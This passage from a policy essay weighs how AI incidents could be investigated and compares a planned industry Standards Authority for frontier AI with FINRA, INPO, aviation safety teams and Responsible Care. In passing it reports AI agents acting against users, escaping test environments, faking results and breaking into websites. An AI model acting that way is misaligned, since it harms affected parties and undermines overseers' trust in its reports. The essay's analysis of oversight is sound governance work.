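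The NTSB listens to cockpit recordings but may publish only a written transcript of the relevant parts. An AI investigator could protect secrets in a similar way, by reading all of a model's reasoning and publishing only extracts. The important change from the OpenAI inquiry would be to let the investigator choose the extracts, after hearing the developer's objections. The investigator would then hold material that competitors and hostile states would like to steal.

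AI has no international rules on which country leads an incident investigation. In aviation, the country where a plane crashes leads, and the countries that registered, designed and built the plane can send representatives. If an American developer's agent breaks into an Australian website during a test by an Israeli contractor, three governments could claim the lead. Prosecutors could also frequently displace an AI investigator, which would make employees less willing to talk. Unauthorised access to a computer is often a crime, and the US National Transportation Safety Board already gives priority to the FBI when the attorney general decides that a crash may have been a deliberate crime.

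METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. If each investigation used as much computing as the one at OpenAI, the computing would cost $17.6 million in total, more than either published estimate of CAISSI's annual budget. Most cases would be much simpler, but an investigator would still have to choose which ones to take. Greene suggests investigating specific events with serious consequences, and only where nobody else can do the work as well.

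Greene also advises waiting until an incident is over, so that investigators don't distract the people trying to contain it. Wijk and colleagues, by contrast, think bringing in outsiders early is very valuable. Both could be right if the investigator secured the records immediately and left most interviews until later.

### Are separate inquiries enough?

There is a reasonable case for continuing to set up a separate inquiry for each serious incident. The outside investigators at OpenAI published their report four weeks after agreeing the terms, whereas the NTSB took about a year to reach its findings on the Washington collision. An AI developer might have retired the model by then. Few people can do this work, and METR can assemble a team without waiting for Congress. OpenAI's staff were also forthcoming and gave the investigators more data than first planned, which they might not have done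 if a lawyer responding to a subpoena had handled every answer. Under its new arrangement with Anthropic, METR can report on that company's incidents without prior approval, so outside investigators may already be gaining some of the freedom that critics want.

But a voluntary inquiry happens only when the company agrees to it, and the company can exclude the most embarrassing questions. Some inquiries also need the consent of several companies. No single developer could have authorised an inquiry into how many separate failures caused the Irregular break-ins, because the investigator would need the records of four developers and their contractor. There is no public evidence that anyone has carried out such an inquiry.

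A permanent AI investigator could be quite small. It would need the legal power to preserve and obtain records from several companies, and enough staff to follow up its recommendations. It could hire METR or similar organisations to do much of the technical analysis, as long as the investigator, not the developer, set the questions and approved the final text.

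## Joint boards and industry self-regulation

On a joint board, companies decide together, sometimes with government, whether every developer must make a change that an investigator has recommended. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create one, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Nuclear operators, airlines and chemical companies have run comparable bodies for decades, with very different results.

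### Hassabis's proposal

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who called in July 2026 for an American body to test the most capable models before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. As described by Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the AI version would work as follows:

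1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. Any model that reaches the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", wherever it comes from and whether or not anyone can download it. All other models are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily submit their frontier models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
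4. It updates the tests often, perhaps every quarter, and eventually writes secret ones without the developers' help.
5. Once the tests prove reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a proposed body that would be funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis wanted it running within months.

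A body that tested every frontier model could notice when two of them had the same flaw. But Hassabis doesn't say whether it would warn the second developer, and he says little about incidents beyond promising that developers would help fix critical vulnerabilities found after release. Testing before release would also miss much of the danger from models that only their developer uses, such as the one that powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in.

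Other chief executives favored different models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could, from its first day, block a release. OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred a US-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis considered his plan compatible with both men's ideas and had discussed it with nearly every major developer before publishing it.

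### How the government dropped out

The Trump administration at first considered taking part. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, relays a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a self-regulatory body under the SEC. The White House drafted an executive order, which then stalled. 李, summarizing The Information's reporting in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the delay to a lack of support inside the administration. One may well have led to the other. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

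The companies were already in talks before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. A few days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on an idea that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

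The Authority doesn't appear to have launched by early December, and none of the three companies has publicly confirmed an opening date. By then the companies were also asking for legislation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that on 30 November Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, and argued that only a law could make every developer comply.

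According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the White House said that the companies behind September's voluntary accord want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether they are following it. This deadline is separate from the Authority's launch. But Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes the accord as asking each company to use a committee of its own board. Such a committee would see only its own company's failures and could not compare them with those of rivals.

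### The Authority's tasks and CAISSI's

Under the plan Li describes, the Authority would support outside testing of models before deployment, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, work out how to put the companies' existing voluntary promises into practice, and accredit auditors.

The rules on incidents could give developers the common format they lack, but no public account of the plan explains whether the Authority would receive the reports or pass them to other members, or what would happen to a company that didn't report. Accreditation might do more for sharing, depending on its conditions. If an auditor had to tell every affected client about a faulty test environment to keep its accreditation, the warning in the Irregular case would not have depended on the contractor's goodwill, though Irregular would still have had to find the fault.

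It is also unclear how the Authority would divide the work with CAISSI. The working group hasn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISSI already does some of this testing, but three of the richest AI developers could easily outspend it, and some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. They want the Authority to add its own tests.

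One sensible division would give CAISSI the tests that depend on classified intelligence and the Authority the rest. Each would need the other's results, because one set of tests may show that a model is skilled at hacking and the other that it tends to ignore instructions. They would also have to coordinate their timing. The June executive order provides for government early access of up to 30 days, and Hassabis proposed a review of up to 30 days. Running one after the other could delay a release by two months, which would give developers a strong reason to skip the voluntary part.

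Auditors might need both accreditation from the Authority and approval from California. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two bills on outside checks, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, while SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute is working with developers on its own account of good practice, which could later feed into formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute doesn't want to make the practices compulsory.

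The working group has discussed several well-known people for the top jobs, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Two of the possible scientific advisers have links to organisations that the Authority would affect. Beth Barnes runs METR, which would presumably seek accreditation, and Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISSI. Some of the people on the list hadn't been approached, so the list may not predict who gets the jobs. But it suggests that experts with no ties to the companies or their evaluators would be hard to find.

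### Who would write the rules

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but his objection, quoted in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, is about who writes them, who can take part and whose interests they protect. A founding member could propose a test that its own models already pass, or a level of security that only a very large company can afford. Li reports similar worries that open-source developers might have to meet standards they had no part in setting.

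Hassabis's answer is that non-frontier models would be exempt and open-source developers would have seats on the board. The exemption should protect many start-ups, at least until their models reach the threshold. But safety advocates point out that people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards, so the exemption also creates a gap. If the Authority lowered its threshold to cover these models, small developers would face the costs that Gomez fears. The board seats are a better answer to Gomez, but Hassabis's proposal doesn't bind the companies now designing the Authority, and they haven't published rules for membership.

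Zuckerberg objected to the government's version, and Li reports that Meta isn't expected to be in the first round of assessments, though its models could be covered later if they reach the threshold. An authority that started without Meta would lack records from one of the four developers whose records are needed to understand the Irregular incidents.

Other critics want the rules to be law. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who heads the safety non-profit LawZero, understood the practical case for a voluntary start but told Fortune that there must be a clear plan for making it mandatory, along with independent audits. Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding international rules. David Robinson, who recently left a senior safety job at OpenAI, said of the White House accord that self-policing is "no substitute for hard law" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s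 calls*, 2026). The researcher Gary Marcus welcomes Hassabis's plan for testing before release, but argues in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* that governments and big technology companies can't be the only ones deciding, especially if the US government may buy stakes in AI companies.

Altman replies that coordination gives companies time to work safely, and that people become frightened when they suspect some developers won't do the right thing. Hassabis always intended a voluntary scheme to lead to a mandatory one. The companies can also fairly say that they looked for government oversight first. But the plan that survived has no public schedule for becoming mandatory, and no public authority oversees it.

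One former participant in the Frontier Model Forum made a more basic objection to Li's sources. Companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions mainly in response to public worry, and these may not solve the problem. The Forum already shares information and develops good practice, so the Authority would need to do something the Forum can't.

### What FINRA has that the Authority lacks

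FINRA is only partly self-regulatory. A US firm that buys and sells securities for the public generally has to join. FINRA can inspect, fine and expel its members, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, and members can appeal to the SEC against punishments. The planned Authority, by contrast, has no published enforcement powers, and a developer that stayed out could still sell its models.

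Even with these powers, FINRA has often been accused of being soft on its members. Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued that it favours the firms that fund it over the investors it is meant to protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar penalty cheaper than following the rules. Kahn also describes an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, while SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, so it has a commercial interest in finding misconduct, though its analysis used public records.

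FINRA is also a poor guide to technical accidents, because much of its work concerns firms that cheat their customers. The nuclear industry's experience is closer to that of an AI developer, which may have a failure that nobody intended and that its own engineers can't explain.

### Nuclear operators as each other's hostages

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the valve in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor wanted to warn its other customers, but the warning never went out. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor's core melted.

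The electricity companies that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. One of its first jobs was to make sure that news of a failure reached every plant. Members report events to INPO, whose engineers look for those that could happen elsewhere and send out warnings with recommendations. INPO's inspectors later check whether each plant has acted on the most important recommendations. No outsider routinely checks whether an AI developer has responded to a warning about another developer's model.

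INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years:

1. A team spends about two weeks at the plant. It includes INPO staff and engineers on loan from other companies' plants.
2. The team watches people run and maintain the reactor, as well as reading their paperwork.
3. It discusses its findings with the plant's managers and the company's chief executive.
4. INPO gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5.
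5. The plant sends INPO a plan for fixing the problems, and the next team checks the results.

INPO doesn't publish the ratings. In his study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes an annual meeting at which its president showed chief executives how every plant had done. Executives whose plants had done worst had to face colleagues whose own businesses might suffer if one of those plants had an accident.

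Poor ratings also cost money, because the companies' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has taken them into account when setting premiums. It has also required INPO membership. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owner of every other large reactor has to contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a direct financial interest in how well other companies run their plants.

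Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted, and its criticism had much more force once the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had closed the plant. The NRC ordered the shutdown in March 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board of directors, and the company's two top executives soon left.

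The NRC can read INPO's inspection reports, but INPO keeps them. The NRC also carries out its own inspections and accepts INPO's accreditation of training programmes as one way to meet federal training rules. This arrangement lets operators speak fairly openly to INPO, but it keeps information from the public. In the 1980s a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain reports on plant events that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep those reports secret, partly because companies might otherwise stop providing them.

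Over INPO's first two decades, American reactors went from producing less than 60% of their maximum possible output around 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which often indicate a fault or a mistake, fell from several per reactor each year to less than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, since it examined plants' maintenance and training, and poor maintenance and training cause many shutdowns. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and in the 1990s many plants passed to larger companies that earned more when the reactors ran without interruption. No group of American plants stayed outside INPO, so its effect can't be measured by comparing members with non-members.

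In early 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid leaking from the reactor had eaten through more than six inches of steel in its lid. Less than half an inch of stainless steel lining was holding back the high-pressure cooling water. INPO's inspections had missed the damage, and so had the NRC's. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002.

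Both the NRC and the industry had circulated warnings about this kind of corrosion since the 1980s, and Davis-Besse's staff had seen acid deposits on the lid. The owner, FirstEnergy, put off a proper cleaning and inspection that would have interrupted production. It later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition, and paid $28 million to settle a criminal case. INPO responded by asking every plant to examine whether its managers put production ahead of safety. An AI authority could be misled in the same way if it relied on developers' descriptions of their own safeguards.

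### How airlines and the government choose what to fix

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, created in the late 1990s, doesn't rate or inspect companies. Airlines, aircraft makers, unions and government agencies including the FAA use it to agree on safety measures, and a representative of the FAA leads it jointly with one from industry. It began with accident records and later added the pooled flight data in ASIAS. The process has four main steps:

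1. A group of experts studies one kind of accident, such as pilots flying a working aircraft into a mountain, and lists what went wrong each time.
2. The group proposes measures and estimates how much of the past risk each would have removed. If a warning device would have prevented half the crashes of one type, and half the fleet will have it, the estimated reduction for that type is a quarter.
3. Another group considers the cost and difficulty of each measure, and the members agree on a plan by consensus.
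4. Airlines, manufacturers and the FAA each carry out their part, and the team monitors the data for signs of progress or new dangers.

One of the team's first priorities was equipment that warns pilots about approaching terrain, which the FAA made compulsory for many aircraft in 2000. Most of the team's measures have been voluntary, but the possibility of a rule discourages airlines from agreeing to a plan and then doing nothing.

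In 1997, a White House commission had set a target of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years. The FAA has credited the team with beating that target, measured as *fatality risk*. To calculate this, analysts add up the proportion of people aboard killed in each crash and divide by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone aboard counts as 1 and a crash that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1, regardless of the plane's size.

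The claim rests on comparing a period before the measures with one after them. Crashes are rare enough for luck to affect that comparison, but luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. A period that averages five fatal crashes would have one or none only about 4% of the time. It is harder to tell how much of the fall was due to the team, because airlines were also replacing old aircraft and flying became safer in much of the world over the same years. The team's estimates for individual measures depend on experts' judgements about accidents the measures might have prevented, so they are useful for choosing between measures but aren't independent evidence that the programme worked.

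The team could rely on decades of accident investigations that had already identified the main ways airliners crash. An AI board would have far less to work with, but it could use the same method on smaller questions. For example, it could take every recorded case in which an agent left its test environment and estimate how many each proposed safeguard would have stopped.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. Canada's chemical association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. Its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the programme in 1988 and required every member to commit to codes covering subjects such as pollution, transport and emergency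 planning.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether this changed what companies did. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a government register where large plants must report how much of each listed chemical they release. The data covered thousands of chemical plants from 1987 to the mid-1990s, including many whose owners had not joined.

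King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would release. Total emissions would have been misleading, because large plants usually release more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others. A company did well on their measure if its plants released less than expected. King and Lenox then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

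The companies that joined tended to be large and to pollute more than expected for their size and type of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some estimates more slowly. Emissions fell across the industry in these years, so the association could truthfully advertise its members' progress, but the programme probably didn't cause it.

King and Lenox suggested that companies could join for good publicity and then do little, because the programme had no effective penalty. Members largely assessed themselves, and the association had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes. The public could therefore learn little about how a plant operated from its owner's membership. If the same happened in AI, the developers with the worst safety records would gain the most from joining the Authority.

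The researchers can't tell from their data whether the programme had other benefits. Plants report their own emissions, and companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The programme also covers more than pollution. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) later examined chemical plants and estimated that membership made accidents much less likely. An accident can destroy a company's own plant, whereas routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours, so members may have followed the advice that protected them and neglected the rest.

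In the 2000s the American association began to require outside certification of members' management systems and to publish some of their results. These changes addressed the weaknesses that King and Lenox had described, but they came well over a decade after the programme started.

### What separates strong boards from weak ones

| | INPO | Commercial Aviation Safety Team | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Planned AI Authority |
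|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | Embarrassment before other chief executives; higher premiums; loss of insurance for leaving | None of its own, but the FAA can make a measure compulsory | Expulsion in theory, not used | Not published |
| **Regulator behind the board** | The NRC can close a plant | The FAA takes part and can regulate | Environmental regulators existed but didn't enforce the codes | None at launch, under the current plan |
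| **Shared exposure** | All owners help pay for a major accident | A crash can frighten passengers away from other airlines | Mostly the industry's reputation | Mostly reputation and the threat of new laws |
| **Inspection** | Engineers from other plants and INPO staff | No inspection of members, but pooled data | Mainly self-assessment | Possibly accredited auditors |

These cases can't show how much each condition contributed, because there are only a few of them and INPO has all four conditions. The two-developer sharing game helps explain why the conditions matter. If sharing lowers a developer's payoff by 8 and raises its rival's by 10, and the discount factor is 0.9, a developer shares only if its rival would discover its silence at least 44% of the time. Adding a fine of 2 for being caught lowers that threshold only to 40%. A penalty of 62, which might represent losing access to a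 large market, lowers it to 10%. Bennett's complaint about FINRA is, in effect, that its fines are closer to the smaller penalty than to the larger one.

A developer loses less by sharing a warning if a rival's accident would hurt it too. If each warning saves the developer an average of 5, its net loss from sharing is 3 instead of 8, and the required chance of discovery falls to about 5%. AI developers have some of this shared exposure, since the Hugging Face break-in led to demands for rules that would bind all of them. But a developer might also win customers from a rival that had an accident. A law could reduce that advantage by making every frontier developer contribute to compensation after a severe incident, as reactor owners must.

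Shared exposure to bad publicity gives members a reason to tell each other about a failure, but also to keep it from everyone else. INPO's confidential ratings are tolerable partly because the NRC has its own inspectors at the plants. An AI authority with the same secrecy, but no regulator able to see its records, might improve its members' safety while leaving victims and foreign institutes uninformed.

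AI developers would find it hard to copy INPO's peer inspections. When INPO began, most electricity companies were regional monopolies, so a visiting engineer couldn't use what they saw to take the host's customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see research worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Outside evaluators such as METR could do much of the inspecting, perhaps with a few specialists on leave from developers and barred for a time from related projects. They would know less about running a frontier developer than INPO's inspectors know about running a reactor, but they would have less reason to be lenient than engineers who inspect each other's companies.

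The Authority's largest weakness is that no regulator backs it. The companies can't fix that by themselves, because competitors that agreed to shut a rival out of the market would risk an antitrust case. Under the November recommendations to Newsom, California would set baseline standards and gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. If the state adopted the recommendations, it could accept the Authority's tests as one way to meet its standards, much as the NRC accepts INPO's accreditation. A developer that left the Authority would then still have to meet the state's standards.
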